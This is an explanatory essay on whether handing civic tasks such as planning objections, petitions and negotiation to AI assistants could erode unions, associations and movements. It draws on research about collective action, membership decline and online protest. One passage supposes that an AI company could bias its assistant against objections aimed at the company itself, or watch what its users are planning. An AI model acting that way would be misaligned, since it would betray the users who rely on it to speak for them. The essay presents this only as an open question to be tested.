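# Could delegating civic action to AI weaken the organized power needed to check it?

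## What is the worry, and what do its terms mean?

AI assistants, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks for a person with little supervision, can now do much of the routine work of taking part in public life, such as following a bill, writing to an official or looking for grounds to object to a building plan. Civic delegation means handing some of this work to an assistant. It ranges from drafting a letter to negotiating or voting. An assistant that negotiates or votes in someone's place is an AI proxy. Some writers hope that civic delegation will bring more people into politics. Others fear that it will weaken the unions, associations, parties and movements through which ordinary people have constrained powerful companies and governments. This fear is especially serious because those who control AI (the companies that build and run the leading systems, and the governments that direct or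 depend on them) may themselves need constraining.

Suppose a company wants to build a data centre, a warehouse of the kind of computers that run AI, in a town. In one version, a thousand residents who have never met each ask an AI assistant to object, and within a day the council has a thousand letters, all worded differently and all citing planning policy. In another, two hundred residents belong to an association that meets every month, collects dues and has a lawyer, and the association sends one letter. If the council ignores the thousand letters, nothing more happens unless the writers separately decide to act again. The association, if ignored, can sue or campaign against councillors at the next election. It can also make a deal, dropping its case in return for a limit on noise. The letter-writers can't do this because nobody can promise that the rest will stop. However, five times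 as many people took part in the letter-writing, perhaps including tenants and shift workers who would never have come to a meeting.

A British platform called Objector already uses AI to help residents write planning objections like the letters in this example, according to eWeek's *How AI Is Fueling a New Wave of Nimbyism* (2025).

### Power, organizing and mobilizing

The association has organized power: the ability of a lasting group to make others take account of it, because its members will act together and keep doing so. Such power depends on leverage, which is anything the group can withhold or impose that the other side cares about. Workers can withhold labour, customers can withhold their business, and residents can delay a permit or expose a developer to legal liability. A letter can inform or persuade on its own, but it has leverage only if the reader suspects that the writer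 may also withhold or impose something, most obviously a vote. Letters once supported that suspicion because writing one took an evening, which made it a costly signal, an act that shows how much someone cares because people who care little would not bother.

Groups gain organized power by organizing, which means building members' relationships, skills and commitment so that they can decide and act together over time. Mobilizing means getting many people to take one action, such as signing a petition or marching, without necessarily building anything that lasts. The political scientist Hahrie Han studied the difference by comparing pairs of local chapters inside two American organizations, one working on health and one on the environment. The chapters in each pair worked on the same issue and drew the same kind of people, but one engaged them much better. In an interview with Good Authority,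 Han said that "lone wolves" rely on information, such as legal briefs and public comments, while mobilizers rely on people, and organizers also invest in developing those people. Han describes mobilizing as activating "people already motivated for action," according to Commons Library's summary of her book *How Organizations Develop Activists*. By this scheme, an AI assistant that files a separate comment for each resident comes closer to creating many lone wolves than to building a movement.

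Han saw mobilizing and organizing as compatible, and the most engaging groups did both. Han's largest example is Barack Obama's 2012 presidential campaign, in which 30,000 volunteers led 10,000 neighbourhood teams that brought in 2.2 million people. In Han's account, the campaign's famous data and technology helped it to mobilize, while recruiting and training volunteer leaders allowed it to organize.

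### Why common interests do not organize themselves

It is not obvious why two hundred neighbours would pay dues at all. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest will often fail to act on it, even when they all agree about what they want. This is the collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if enough people contributed, but each person does better by leaving it to others. In a later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), Olson gave the example of farmers who would all profit from a tariff on imports. If the tariff passes, farmers benefit whether or not they paid dues to the farm lobby, and one person's dues are very unlikely to decide whether it passes.

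Some invented figures for the town show how strong the effect is. Suppose that blocking the data centre is worth £1,000 to each of a thousand households, and that a court case costs £50,000. Together the households stand to gain £1 million, and £50 from each would pay for the case. But a self-interested household will contribute only if

Δp × v > c,

where v is what success is worth to it (£1,000), c is the cost of contributing (£50) and Δp is the amount by which its own contribution raises the chance of success. It would have to believe that its £50 raises the chance by more than five percentage points. One payment in a thousand will rarely do that.

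Olson thought that small groups could escape the problem, because each member receives a large share of any gain and notices when another member shirks. Large groups need what he called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that each person receives depending on whether they contribute. A union may make membership a condition of employment. American farm organizations deducted their dues from the rebates that farmers received from associated cooperatives, and medical and legal associations offer their members journals, referrals and insurance. Olson concluded that the political strength of large lobbies is mostly a by-product of these other activities. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom recalled that his argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Stated that starkly, it is too strong, since people do join causes out of conviction. Olson himself wrote that the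 theory was not particularly useful for studying religious and philanthropic groups.

The theory has mixed implications for civic delegation. If an assistant cuts the cost of objecting to ten pence worth of someone's time, a letter is worth sending even if the household believes it raises the chance of success by only one in ten thousand. The lower cost therefore gets round the collective action problem for letters. An assistant helps less when a household must pay a £50 share of a lawsuit, and very little with a strike, where the cost is lost wages. It might even make an association harder to sustain. If some residents joined for advice on planning law, an assistant that gives them the same advice at home removes a selective incentive to belong.

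John Kenneth Galbraith, another economist, was more confident that opposition would form. In a chapter from 1952 that opens *The Essential Galbraith* (2001), he argued that economic power tends to provoke an opposing power among the people subject to it, which he called countervailing power. More broadly, the term means power built up on one side of a relationship to balance power on the other. Galbraith's clearest case was American steel. In the early 1920s, steelworkers had a twelve-hour day and a seventy-two-hour week, with a twenty-four-hour stint every two weeks when the shifts changed over. Customers who disliked a mill's prices could go elsewhere, but workers normally could not, and Galbraith thought the steel companies' own power did more than the talents of union leaders to create the steelworkers' union. Large grocery chains also used countervailing power, forcing down food manufacturers'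 prices by keeping them unsure of the next big order.

Olson listed countervailing power among the theories that assume, wrongly in his view, that groups with a common interest will act on it. Galbraith did acknowledge that countervailing power needs some minimum capacity for organization, and he later admitted carrying the idea "somewhat to the extreme". Economists still dispute the idea. Snyder's (2008) survey of the research, *Countervailing Power*, found it unclear whether the discounts that big retailers win reach their customers, and in some models stronger retailers can leave shoppers paying more.

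The grocery chains bargained "by proxy", in Galbraith's phrase, for shoppers who had not joined any organization. He judged the chains roughly as effective as Scandinavia's consumer cooperatives, but he thought they were why large cooperatives never grew up in the United States, because the chains had taken the available gains first. This looks like substitution, in which an easy action or tool replaces a harder one that people would otherwise have used. American shoppers got a capable bargainer but no organization of their own, and whether that was a good trade depends on how closely the chains' interests matched theirs.

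### The argument, premise by premise

The worry about civic delegation comes down to four premises.

1. Easy tools can replace the work that builds organizations.
2. Organizations have power that separate messages lack.
3. AI assistants extend easy action to far more of civic life.
4. Constraining those who control AI needs that power.

Anyone who accepts all four should expect heavy civic delegation to weaken a check on those who control AI. Rejecting any one of them is enough to avoid the conclusion, at least in this form. Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han wrote in *AI and Democratic Publics* (2025) that there was no developed literature on the benefits and drawbacks of AI for traditional democratic organizations. There is little direct evidence, so most of it has to come from research on related questions.

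The case for premise 1 starts from what people used to gain from slower ways of organizing. Han told Good Authority that a thousand petition signatures once took weeks on the streets, and that a well-written email to the right list can now collect them in hours. The old way was inefficient, but volunteers spent those weeks talking to people and learning how to persuade. Many activists Han met felt vaguely uneasy that all the new activity was not leading to something bigger. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci has made a related argument about protests that gather quickly online. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) adds the concern that individuals who leave the forming of opinions to AI may become less able to reason for themselves. The law professors Hartzog and Silbey go much further in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), calling current AI systems "a death sentence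 for civic institutions" because they isolate people and erode expertise. Membership figures from before and after online tools arrived would help test the premise, though a decline could have many causes. So would experiments that offer an easy action to some people at random and then count how many go on to a harder one. The easy action does not replace a harder one if the people who take it would otherwise have done nothing.

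Farrell and Han illustrate the power of organizations (premise 2) with ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes 46 Islamic centres and community organizations, 500 child-care centres, rural groups and churches. Its organizers meet for four hours every other Monday, and leaders from each part meet for three hours a month. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, progressive Christians in the coalition were furious, while Muslim and some rural members supported the ruling. The coalition held together after difficult talks, and in 2023 it helped pass a large package of social legislation through a state senate with a one-vote majority. People sending separate messages could not have negotiated that truce. But ISAIAH is a success story, and Farrell and Han say that most such groups do not work this way. Better evidence would compare how officials treat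 organized groups and unconnected letter-writers on similar issues, and which of them change decisions.

Earlier tools made it easy to sign, share and donate. Assistants also read the documents, draft the arguments and follow up, and they may come to bargain. Premise 3 is that the effect will therefore be larger this time. The idea predates these assistants, and *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) traces proposals for software that takes part in politics on people's behalf back to at least 2005. How far the premise holds depends on what assistants can reliably complete and what public bodies will accept from them.

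Premise 4 is about where power over AI comes from. Lin and Ganz, in *AI and Practicing Democracy*, cite Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, for the view that the key to regulating AI at present is to "build a movement". The way to test the premise is to look at what has changed AI companies' conduct. If judges, investors, rival firms or a few determined legislators brought about most of those changes without a membership organization behind them, the premise is weaker.

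This case differs from earlier worries about petitions and social media campaigns on issues such as farming or housing because the party that people need to check may also supply the tool they use to check it. The firm whose model writes a resident's objection to a data centre may be the firm that will rent it. That firm decides what the assistant will help with, and may be able to see what its users are planning. A near parallel is the company union, which an employer sets up or pays for, and which American law has forbidden since 1935. The same firm could also supply the authorities that receive the objections. English councils are to try out a Google-built AI tool for processing planning applications, which the Financial Times presented as a counter to a flood of AI-written objections, according to the surveyors' magazine Land Journal. None of this proves that any company biases its assistant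 in its own favour. Researchers could test for that by giving assistants matched requests, some aimed at their maker and others at a different firm, and comparing the help they give. People can also switch to a competitor's assistant or run a model on their own machines, so how much they depend on one supplier is an empirical question too.

### The opposing argument

The worry assumes that people have organizations to lose. Most do not belong to an effective one, and Olson's theory explains why. He observed that most consumers in every major country lack an organization that works mainly for them, and that the unemployed are not organized anywhere. Selective incentives are more available to established groups. For example, doctors and lawyers usually organized before manual workers, and skilled workers before unskilled ones. Olson concluded that collective action has, on the whole, a "strong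 anti-egalitarian and pro-establishment impact". Defending existing organized power therefore partly means defending the advantages of those who already have it.

Ordinary participation is skewed in the same way. Timour Kosters, in *AI and the Cost of Democratic Coordination*, cites US census and AmeriCorps data in which 9% of Americans attended a public meeting about a local issue in the year to September 2023, and a 2018 Pew survey in which 23% had contacted an elected official in the past year. A study of planning meetings in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns found that participants were more likely to be older, male, longtime residents and homeowners. Kosters imagines a Tuesday hearing at 7 p.m. about 72 flats near a station. Renters are at work, parents are putting children to bed, and the officials treat whoever is in the room as the public. The two hundred members of the residents'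 association may be much the same people. A tenant who gets an assistant to explain the plan and send an objection has not given up organizing, because they would otherwise have said nothing.

Easier coordination could also help people organize, not just send messages. Someone has to find others with the same complaint, arrange the meeting and read the four-hundred-page application, and these chores are hardest for people with little time or money. *The Algorithmic Hand* (2025) suggests that AI could make organizing easier and make it harder for institutions to ignore citizens. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) goes further and proposes that agents that know their users' preferences could attend public consultations in their place. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) discusses campaigns in which real people post coordinated AI-written messages. It compares the best case to a labour union and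 argues that the result depends on who governs the hub that coordinates the campaign.

Supporters of this view also see dangers. Kosters warns of participation so automated that "everyone feels represented and nobody feels responsible". *Agentic Inequality* (2025) points out that wealthy people could buy better agents, which would bring back the old advantage in a new form. The hopeful case therefore needs evidence on who uses assistants for civic work, whether officials give those people's views any weight, and whether some of them later join or found groups. If the new objections come mainly from the homeowners who already filled Tuesday's meeting, easier participation will have increased the slant toward them.

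## Were membership organizations already shrinking before people could act online?

By the late 1990s, when large numbers of people first began to sign petitions and give money online, American fraternal orders, women's clubs and unions had been shrinking for decades, and British unions had lost 40% of the members they had in 1979. This timing matters for the claim that easy tools replace organizing (premise 1), because online tools cannot have started the decline, although they may have affected what came next. There is a better case for blaming an older technology, the computerized mailing list, for part of the decline.

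### From local chapters to mailing lists

The best-known history of the change is *Diminished Democracy* (2003) by Theda Skocpol, a political scientist. Her 2004 address *Voice and Inequality* gives many of the figures. In 1955, more than two dozen American federations each enrolled between 1% and 12% of all adults. Apart from the main union federation, most were fraternal orders, veterans' groups, religious groups and civic associations. They had local chapters and relied largely on members' dues for money. The largest had 15,000 to 17,000 chapters, and each chapter needed 12 to 18 officers and committee leaders a year, so a single federation might have to fill 200,000 or more volunteer posts. Skocpol's team estimated that 3% to 5% of American adults held a leadership role in one of the twenty largest federations in 1955. The local elite could not fill all these posts, so factory and clerical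 workers also learned to run meetings, keep accounts and speak in public.

These skills had political uses. Between half and two-thirds of the twenty largest associations took part in legislative campaigns or public crusades. The American Legion, a veterans' federation, drafted the GI Bill of 1944, which paid for veterans' education. It lobbied for the bill through thousands of local posts.

The number of national associations rose from about 6,000 in 1960 to about 23,000 in 1990, but many of the new ones were think tanks, law groups or foundations with no members. Others reached their supporters by post. In *Associations Without Members*, an essay in The American Prospect, Skocpol compared two women's organizations at their peaks. The General Federation of Women's Clubs had 826,000 members in 15,168 clubs in 1955, about 54 per club. The National Organization for Women had 280,000 members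 and 800 chapters in 1993, about 350 per chapter. The largest of the newer groups, the American Association of Retired Persons, had 33 million members, but only 5% to 10% of them belonged to a chapter. It had grown by offering commercial discounts, much as Olson's theory of selective incentives would predict.

Skocpol gave several causes for the decline, some of which are hard to regret. Nearly all of the old federations excluded people by race, and most separated men from women. In a 1997 survey, 90% of Americans said they would be very unlikely to join a group with a history of racial discrimination. Educated women who had once run local clubs took paid jobs, and the Vietnam War weakened the ideal of military brotherhood that had held many men's groups together. Congress also passed more laws and hired more expert staff, and federal courts became more willing to hear class actions, so a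 group with lawyers and lobbyists could get results without chapters in every district.

The remaining cause was a new way to fund organizations. Marian Wright Edelman founded the Children's Defense Fund with foundation grants and an expert staff. John Gardner started Common Cause, a group that lobbies for government reform, with money from wealthy friends and purchased mailing lists. An organization that could raise money by post had less reason to hold meetings. Skocpol quoted two researchers who said that direct-mail members appeal to the executives of such groups because "they contribute without 'meddling'".

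The best support for premise 1 in the history of the decline is that a cheaper technology removed the need for local branches. Before the late 1960s, the database software that makes mass mailing profitable did not exist, so anyone who wanted national influence had to build branches. The change came mainly from leaders, who found that they could raise money and get a hearing without chapters, rather than from members who found writing a cheque more convenient than going to meetings. If AI assistants have a similar effect, it may appear first inside associations, for example when a residents' group lets an assistant draft the objection that a committee of volunteers used to write.

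Modern mass recruitment did not require groups to give up local units. The National Rifle Association, the National Right to Life Committee and the Christian Coalition all used it and still grew as federations with local units. Skocpol attributes this to conservatives at first feeling shut out of Washington, which gave them more reason to organize across many districts. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, grew from about 15,000 members in 1960 to 565,000 in 1990, with 378 local groups.

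### How much really declined?

In *Bowling Alone* (2000), Robert Putnam, another Harvard political scientist, documented individuals' falling participation in many kinds of civic activity in the last decades of the twentieth century. Skocpol used Putnam's membership data to show that membership had fallen most in blue-collar unions and chapter-based federations since the Second World War, and much less in elite professional societies. Putnam was as doubtful as Skocpol about the new mailing-list groups, in which he thought membership was essentially "an honorific rhetorical device for fundraising".

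Putnam and Skocpol disagreed about the cause of the decline. Putnam called for a civic revival that would begin with individual citizens, according to a review in Washington Monthly. Skocpol mainly objected that explanations based on the gradual choices of millions of people don't account for how suddenly organizations changed, or how far elites led the change. Her evidence includes the affiliations that Massachusetts state senators have listed in official records since 1920. Until 1960, at least four-fifths of the senators claimed membership of fraternal, veterans' or similar groups. After 1965, younger and older senators alike stopped listing these groups and began to list advocacy groups and the boards of non-profit institutions. Male senators dropped the fraternal and veterans' groups sooner than other men in the state did. In The American Prospect's *Unsolved Mysteries*, Skocpol also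 rejected the conservative view that the welfare state and voluntary associations are opposites, since historically they had grown together.

Others doubt that Americans became less sociable. The sociologist Robert Wuthnow found that 75 million of them, 40% of adults, belonged to a small group that met regularly, such as a Bible study class or a twelve-step programme. Skocpol accepted much of this but thought it missed the point, because "more voices are not the same thing as increased democratic capacity". A book club, for example, gives its members no leverage over a legislature.

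*Replacing Members with Managers* (Walker, McCarthy and Baumgartner, 2011) tested Skocpol's argument most directly, tracing 4,832 national public-affairs groups through successive editions of a directory, the *Encyclopedia of Associations*. Membership groups remained between 59% and 69% of the total from the late 1960s to the late 1990s. The share of groups without members was highest in 1968, whereas it should have risen over time if staff-run groups had driven out membership groups. The proportion of membership groups with local, state or regional chapters rose from about 21% in 1974 to over 40% in 1998. Among peace and human rights groups, more staff-run organizations in one year predicted more new membership organizations in the next.

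However, Walker and colleagues counted organizations rather than members, so a federation that loses half a million members still counts as one organization. Their data come from one of the directory's sixteen sections, and unions are listed in another. They also thought membership probably no longer meant quite what it once had. Their results are good evidence that professional advocates did not crowd out new membership groups in the same field, but they don't contradict the shrinking of the old federations, which matters most for premise 1.

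### Union membership

Unions keep better records than lodges and have more obvious leverage. In Britain, union membership peaked at 13.2 million in 1979, fell to 7.9 million by 1996 and stood at 6.7 million in 2023–24, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Trade union membership, UK, 1995 to 2025* (2026). About four-fifths of the loss had occurred by 1996, when few people were online, and the decline slowed as the internet spread. The share of employees in a union fell from 32.4% in 1995 to 22.4% in 2025, partly because the workforce grew.

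In the United States, the union membership rate halved from 20.1% in 1983, when comparable figures begin, to 10.0% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). The number of members fell only from 17.7 million to 14.7 million, but at the 1983 rate there would now be about 29 million. The rate is 5.9% in the private sector, 32.9% in the public sector, and 1.3% in professional and technical services.

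The pattern of union membership losses in Britain suggests that changes in work mattered more than changes in communication. The membership rate fell from about 35% in 1995 to 19.6% in 2025 among men, and from just under 30% to 25.2% among women. Men and women got the internet at about the same time but held different jobs. The Department for Business and Trade points to the loss of manufacturing jobs, held mostly by men, and the growth of education and health care, where most workers are women and unions are strong.

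The latest figures are slightly better for unions. British membership rose by 192,000 in 2025, the largest annual increase since current records began in 1995, according to *A record-breaking rise in trade union membership* by the TUC, the federation of British unions. In the United States, unions represented 16.5 million workers in 2025, including non-members covered by a union contract. That was 463,000 more than in 2024 and the most in sixteen years, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Union membership rose in 2025*. One year's change is weak evidence, especially because the American survey is missing a month of data due to a government shutdown and the British survey has had small samples.

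### What online groups changed

MoveOn, which became the largest American online campaign group, began in 1998 during the scandal over President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky. Two software entrepreneurs, Joan Blades and Wes Boyd, posted a petition asking Congress to censure Clinton and "move on". It gathered 100,000 signatures within a week and eventually half a million, but had little effect on Congress, so the founders started asking the signers to lobby. Ten years later MoveOn had 19 full-time staff and more than 4.5 million email addresses, and it raised over $88 million for Barack Obama's campaign.

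In *The MoveOn Effect*, a paper he later expanded into a book, the political scientist David Karpf (2009) argued that MoveOn's main innovation was a new definition of membership. Direct-mail groups had already turned the member from a participant into a small donor. MoveOn turned the donor into a "message recipient", counting anyone on its email list as a member. In The Journalist's Resource's *Research chat* (2012), Karpf said that when you ask a group of people who is on MoveOn's list, some raise their hands, and most of those lower them when you ask who is a member.

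| Period | What members typically did | Main source of money | Dominant type of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800s–1960s | Attended meetings, held office | Dues | Federations with members from different classes |
| 1970s–early 2000s | Posted cheques, wrote letters | Direct mail, wealthy donors, grants | Professional groups with a single issue |
| From 2000 | Voted online, went to local meetups | Online appeals, wealthy donors, grants | Online groups with many issues |

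*Three generations of American political associations, adapted from Karpf.*

The looser definition made sense because an extra email costs almost nothing. Direct-mail groups paid postage on every letter, so they had to drop people who were unlikely to give. MoveOn could keep millions of barely interested people on its list and use them to test messages. It sent versions of an appeal to small samples, compared how many people opened and acted on each one, and sent only the successful versions to the whole list. Campaign groups also treat these responses as a rough guide to what their supporters want, a practice Karpf called "a lightweight listening technique" in Good Authority's *The reason why your inbox is flooded with political e-mail*.

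MoveOn's members voted on whom to endorse for president and which issues to put first, but the staff chose the questions and no rule required them to consult members. The Sierra Club had a 133-page manual on how its branches and national body decide whom to endorse, partly to stop outsiders from taking over the process. MoveOn had little need for such protection because an influx of newcomers only made its list longer.

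Karpf also had an explanation for why older advocacy groups struggled. Direct mail loses money at first, as he showed with an example from a fundraising handbook. A group posts 10,000 letters at 35 cents each, which costs $3,500, and 1% of the recipients send $25, which brings in $2,500. The group has paid $1,000 to find 100 donors, or $10 each. The scheme makes sense only if

average later giving per donor > (cost of mailing − first gifts) ÷ number of new donors,

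leaving aside the smaller cost of asking them again. When younger people stopped paying by post, fewer of them answered, and the right-hand side rose. At one progressive organization that Karpf did not name, it went from $7 in 2000 to over $40 in the summer of 2008.

Moving the same appeals to email did not solve the problem. The online appeals that raised the most money were tied to the day's news and to a particular purpose, such as $25 to put an advertisement on television. Money given for an advertisement can't pay for an office, a personnel department or staff training, which the older groups had funded from direct mail. MoveOn's policy was to have no offices. According to Karpf, new groups grew because they were suited to the only kind of small donation that was increasing, while the older groups' income dwindled.

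The evidence for this was thin in 2009. Fundraising data were private, so Karpf relied on industry reports, interviews and that one organization's costs. The groups he thought most at risk were professional advocacy organizations that already treated most members as donors. He expected only indirect effects on unions, which had never recruited by direct mail. So even if Karpf was right, the internet mainly disrupted the groups that had come after the old federations. Karpf was fairly hopeful about participation. MoveOn had about 250 local councils, each with at least four active members, and he thought such experiments might recover some of what the direct-mail era had lost.

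### Why some chapters still thrived

National trends don't show how much branches of the same organization can differ. For *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), Hahrie Han compared pairs of chapters within two organizations, which she calls People for the Environment and the National Association of Doctors, by interviewing chapter leaders and observing how they worked. In each pair, one chapter had many more active members than the other. Access to technology is unlikely to explain the difference, because both chapters belonged to the same organization at the same time.

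According to *What can EA community builders learn from citizen groups*, a summary of the book, the stronger chapters built up a pool of prospects, looked for potential leaders in it and trained them. Commons Library quotes Han as calling mobilizing "transactional" and organizing "transformational". A mobilizer divides the work into small requests that each person can meet alone, and makes them as easy as possible. An organizer gives people work that requires cooperation and some judgement, and coaches them through it. In the town facing a data centre, a mobilizer might email every tenant a link to the objection form, while an organizer might ask one tenant to bring five neighbours to a meeting and talk with her afterwards about how it went.

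Because Han chose chapters that were already strong or weak, the comparison can't rule out that keen members made organizing possible, rather than the reverse. But a larger study, *Leadership, Membership, and Voice* (Andrews, Ganz and colleagues, 2010), also suggests that organizing matters. The researchers surveyed local Sierra Club groups and their leaders. Resources and a favourable setting helped, but the researchers put more weight on leadership and on how the groups ran themselves.

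### Cause, stopgap or obstacle

Digital tools cannot have started the decline, because it began before people could act online. The senators stopped listing their lodge memberships in the 1960s, and most of the fall in British union membership came before the web was in common use. Online tools could have added to later losses, but British union membership fell more slowly after 1996, which gives no sign that they did.

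A second reading, which fits the dates best, is that online groups filled a gap. Most people who joined MoveOn's list in its first decade had no thriving local chapter to leave, and the nearest alternative was often an organization that asked for donations. For them, joining MoveOn should be compared with doing nothing or donating by post. Associations had not vanished, however. Han, in *How Do Effective Associations Spur Citizen Engagement?*, put the number of politically active Americans affiliated with one at more than 60 million, nearly four-fifths of all politically active Americans, though that includes people whose association was MoveOn.

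The third possibility, that digital tools slowed a recovery, also fits the dates but is much harder to test. It is plausible because campaigners who can collect half a million signatures online have less reason to spend years founding chapters, and donations raised for today's advertisement don't pay an organizer's salary. In 2004 Skocpol saw new experiments with federated organizing in the labour and environmental movements, and nobody can observe how far these would have gone without the internet. The evidence against this possibility is that Han's stronger chapters used both easy and demanding forms of participation, and that unions grew in 2025 among workers who had every online alternative. A better test would compare similar towns that got broadband early and late, and count how many chapters each gained or lost.

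## Are movements that gather quickly online more fragile?

Protest movements can operate without chapters or dues, so the decline of the old federations did not necessarily weaken them. Online tools have also changed protest more visibly than most other kinds of collective action, since a few posts can now bring enough people to fill a square within a day. If easy tools replace the work that builds organizations (premise 1), movements that rely on those tools should draw large crowds and then have trouble doing anything else.

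Tufekci (2017) argued in *Twitter and Tear Gas* that movements that gather quickly online are often more fragile. The book draws on interviews with hundreds of people about the 2013 occupation of Gezi Park in Istanbul, and on a survey of more than a thousand people who joined the 2011 protests in Cairo's Tahrir Square. Tufekci compares the internet to the Sherpas who carry oxygen and fix ropes for inexperienced climbers on Mount Everest. The climbers get much higher than they could alone, but they are in serious danger if a storm comes.

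### Why a march can worry a government

Few crowds could overpower a modern state. Even in the Iranian revolution of 1979, one of the largest of modern times, at most about 10% of the population protested. Tufekci therefore thinks a protest's power comes mainly from what a government can infer about the protesters' other abilities.

The book focuses on three of these capacities. Narrative capacity is the ability to win attention and get the public to take the movement's account of a problem seriously. Disruptive capacity is the ability to interrupt business as usual and withstand the consequences. Electoral or institutional capacity is the ability to unseat politicians or change how institutions behave. Narrative capacity mainly helps a movement persuade people, while the other two give it leverage.

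A government can't rely on a movement's own claims about its strength, so it looks for signals that are hard to fake. Tufekci compares these to the way a gazelle sometimes leaps high on the spot while grazing. Only a fit gazelle can jump like that, so a lion does better to chase a different one. A gazelle with springs on its hooves would get the same protection without the muscles, but only until lions learned that the leap could be faked. In the same way, a march of a hundred thousand people used to show that its organizers could recruit, transport and feed that many people, and could probably do it again. A government can infer much less from a march of the same size that began with a hashtag.

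Some online acts are risky enough to show real commitment. Tufekci thought that the Chinese dissident Ai Weiwei's defiant tweets were riskier than many of the American antiwar marches she had joined.

The argument about signals is hard to test because it concerns what officials believed. Tufekci writes that the authorities facing the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955 "must have understood" that more than bus revenue was at stake. That is a reasonable guess, but it isn't evidence from the officials themselves.

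### Car pools and a sound system

The boycott began after police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested Rosa Parks, who had refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Jo Ann Robinson, who taught at a local college, printed 52,000 leaflets with the help of two students. Montgomery had 68 African American organizations, including churches, women's groups and unions, and they helped the leaflet reach almost every African American home within a day.

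The organizers had planned a one-day boycott, but it lasted a year. They ran a car pool of about 325 private cars, with 43 dispatch stations and 42 pick-up stations, from five in the morning until ten at night. They had to raise money for fuel and fight a series of court cases. Someone bombed Martin Luther King's house while his wife and baby were inside. A temporary ban on the car pool forced many people to walk for hours each day, but they still stayed off the buses.

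The 1963 March on Washington took six months to prepare. Bayard Rustin, who ran the logistics, feared disorder if the crowd couldn't hear instructions. He persuaded unions he had worked with for years to pay for a $16,000 sound system, when most marches used one that cost $1,000 or $2,000. Somebody sabotaged the system the night before the march. Another organizer appealed directly to the attorney general, and army technicians rebuilt it overnight. The organizers kept mayonnaise out of the packed lunches in case it spoiled in the August heat. They also had to persuade John Lewis, a student leader, to soften a speech that called the government's civil rights bill "too little and too late".

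Tufekci calls the benefits a group gains from such work "network internalities". People who repeatedly solve problems together, even dull ones, learn whom to trust, how to delegate and how to reach decisions that everyone will accept. An AI assistant could probably match Montgomery's drivers with passengers in minutes. If Tufekci is right, using one would have saved the boycotters many meetings, but they would also have lost some of what the meetings taught them.

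It is hard to tell how much they learned from running the car pool, however, because the 68 organizations existed before Parks's arrest. People who already trusted each other may have been good at running one from the start. The boycott shows more clearly what established organizations can do than how joint work creates them.

### Stuck in the square

The Gezi protests began with a small group that opposed the government's plans for a park in central Istanbul. After police burned the group's tents early one morning, the news spread on Twitter, and thousands of people had gathered by evening. Hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps millions, eventually took part across Turkey. The polling firm KONDA found that 69% of the protesters in the park had first heard of the protests through social media. Only about 21% had any tie to a political party or non-governmental organization.

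When the government invited the protesters to negotiate, it was unclear who should go. The government first invited some people with no connection to the movement, including television actors, and protesters in the park jeered. It then invited activists and leaders of organizations that had taken part. Many protesters found them more acceptable, but the government had still chosen them. The talks in Ankara ended at about three in the morning, and the crowd in the park then watched on a screen as a prominent activist outlined the government's offer, a national vote on the park's future. Some cheered and others booed. A residents' association can agree to drop a lawsuit in return for a limit on noise, but nobody at Gezi had the authority to accept or refuse an offer for everyone else.

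Tufekci calls what tends to follow "tactical freeze". The members of such a movement have agreed only on the demand or action that first brought them together. They have no accepted way to agree on another, so they keep returning to the first. The crowd in Tahrir Square wanted President Hosni Mubarak to resign, and after eighteen days he did. A military council took over, but the protesters had no procedure for negotiating with it or for deciding whether to stay, and most went home within days. For the next two years, activists kept trying to fill the square again. Many boycotted Egypt's first elections after the uprising, and in 2013 the army seized power. The civil rights movement, by contrast, moved from bus boycotts to sit-ins, freedom rides and city-wide campaigns between 1955 and 1964.

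Occupy Wall Street, which began in a small New York park in September 2011, had great narrative capacity but little capacity of other kinds. Protests spread to almost a thousand cities, and the slogan "We are the 99 percent" helped make inequality a national issue. After police cleared the park, the movement had no way to agree on a next step. Almost no member of Congress lost a seat because of it, and inequality in the United States continued to grow. Many participants became active again in 2016, when Bernie Sanders ran for president.

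### How much is due to the technology?

Tufekci does not think the tools are solely responsible. The movements in the book were mostly left-wing and anti-authoritarian, and many of their members distrusted leaders and elections on principle. They had good reasons, since governments have often bribed or killed movement leaders. During the Tahrir protests, Mubarak's government invited Wael Ghonim to the presidential palace. Ghonim had founded the Facebook page that helped start the protests, and Tufekci thinks the government probably wanted to buy him off or intimidate him. Either would have been useless, because Ghonim had no power to send the crowd home.

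The Tea Party, an American conservative movement, shows that a movement can start quickly online without ending in a freeze. In February 2009, a television commentator's rant against mortgage relief went viral. Less than two months later, more than half a million people attended over 500 rallies, organized mostly online and with little formal structure. The movement then concentrated on elections, and Tufekci judges that it arguably affected American policy more than Occupy did. Its members were also wealthier than average, which may have made that shift easier. In Greece and Spain, small groups broke away from leaderless protest movements to found the parties Syriza and Podemos, and by 2015 Syriza was leading the Greek government.

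People can therefore build an organization after their first big protest as well as before it. Tufekci suggests treating a large march today as the start of a movement's development, whereas the March on Washington came after years of organizing. We then need to know how often people go on to build an organization, which a few famous cases can't show. The civil rights movement was exceptionally successful, and many well-organized campaigns have failed.

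### Counting revolutions

In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), the political scientist Erica Chenoweth counted 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to remove a national leader or win territorial independence. Of these, 325 relied overwhelmingly on nonviolent methods such as protests and strikes. Chenoweth counted a campaign as successful if it brought down the government or won independence within a year of its peak. Among campaigns that had ended, 51% of the nonviolent ones and 26% of the violent ones succeeded. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns was highest in the 1990s and then fell sharply.

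| Period | Average peak participation, as a share of the population | Success rate | Share with a violent fringe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 2% | Over 40% | 30–35% |
| 1990s | 2.7% | Up to 65% | 30–35% |
| 2010s | 1.3% | Under 34% | Over 50% |

*Nonviolent campaigns to remove a national leader or win independence, from Chenoweth.*

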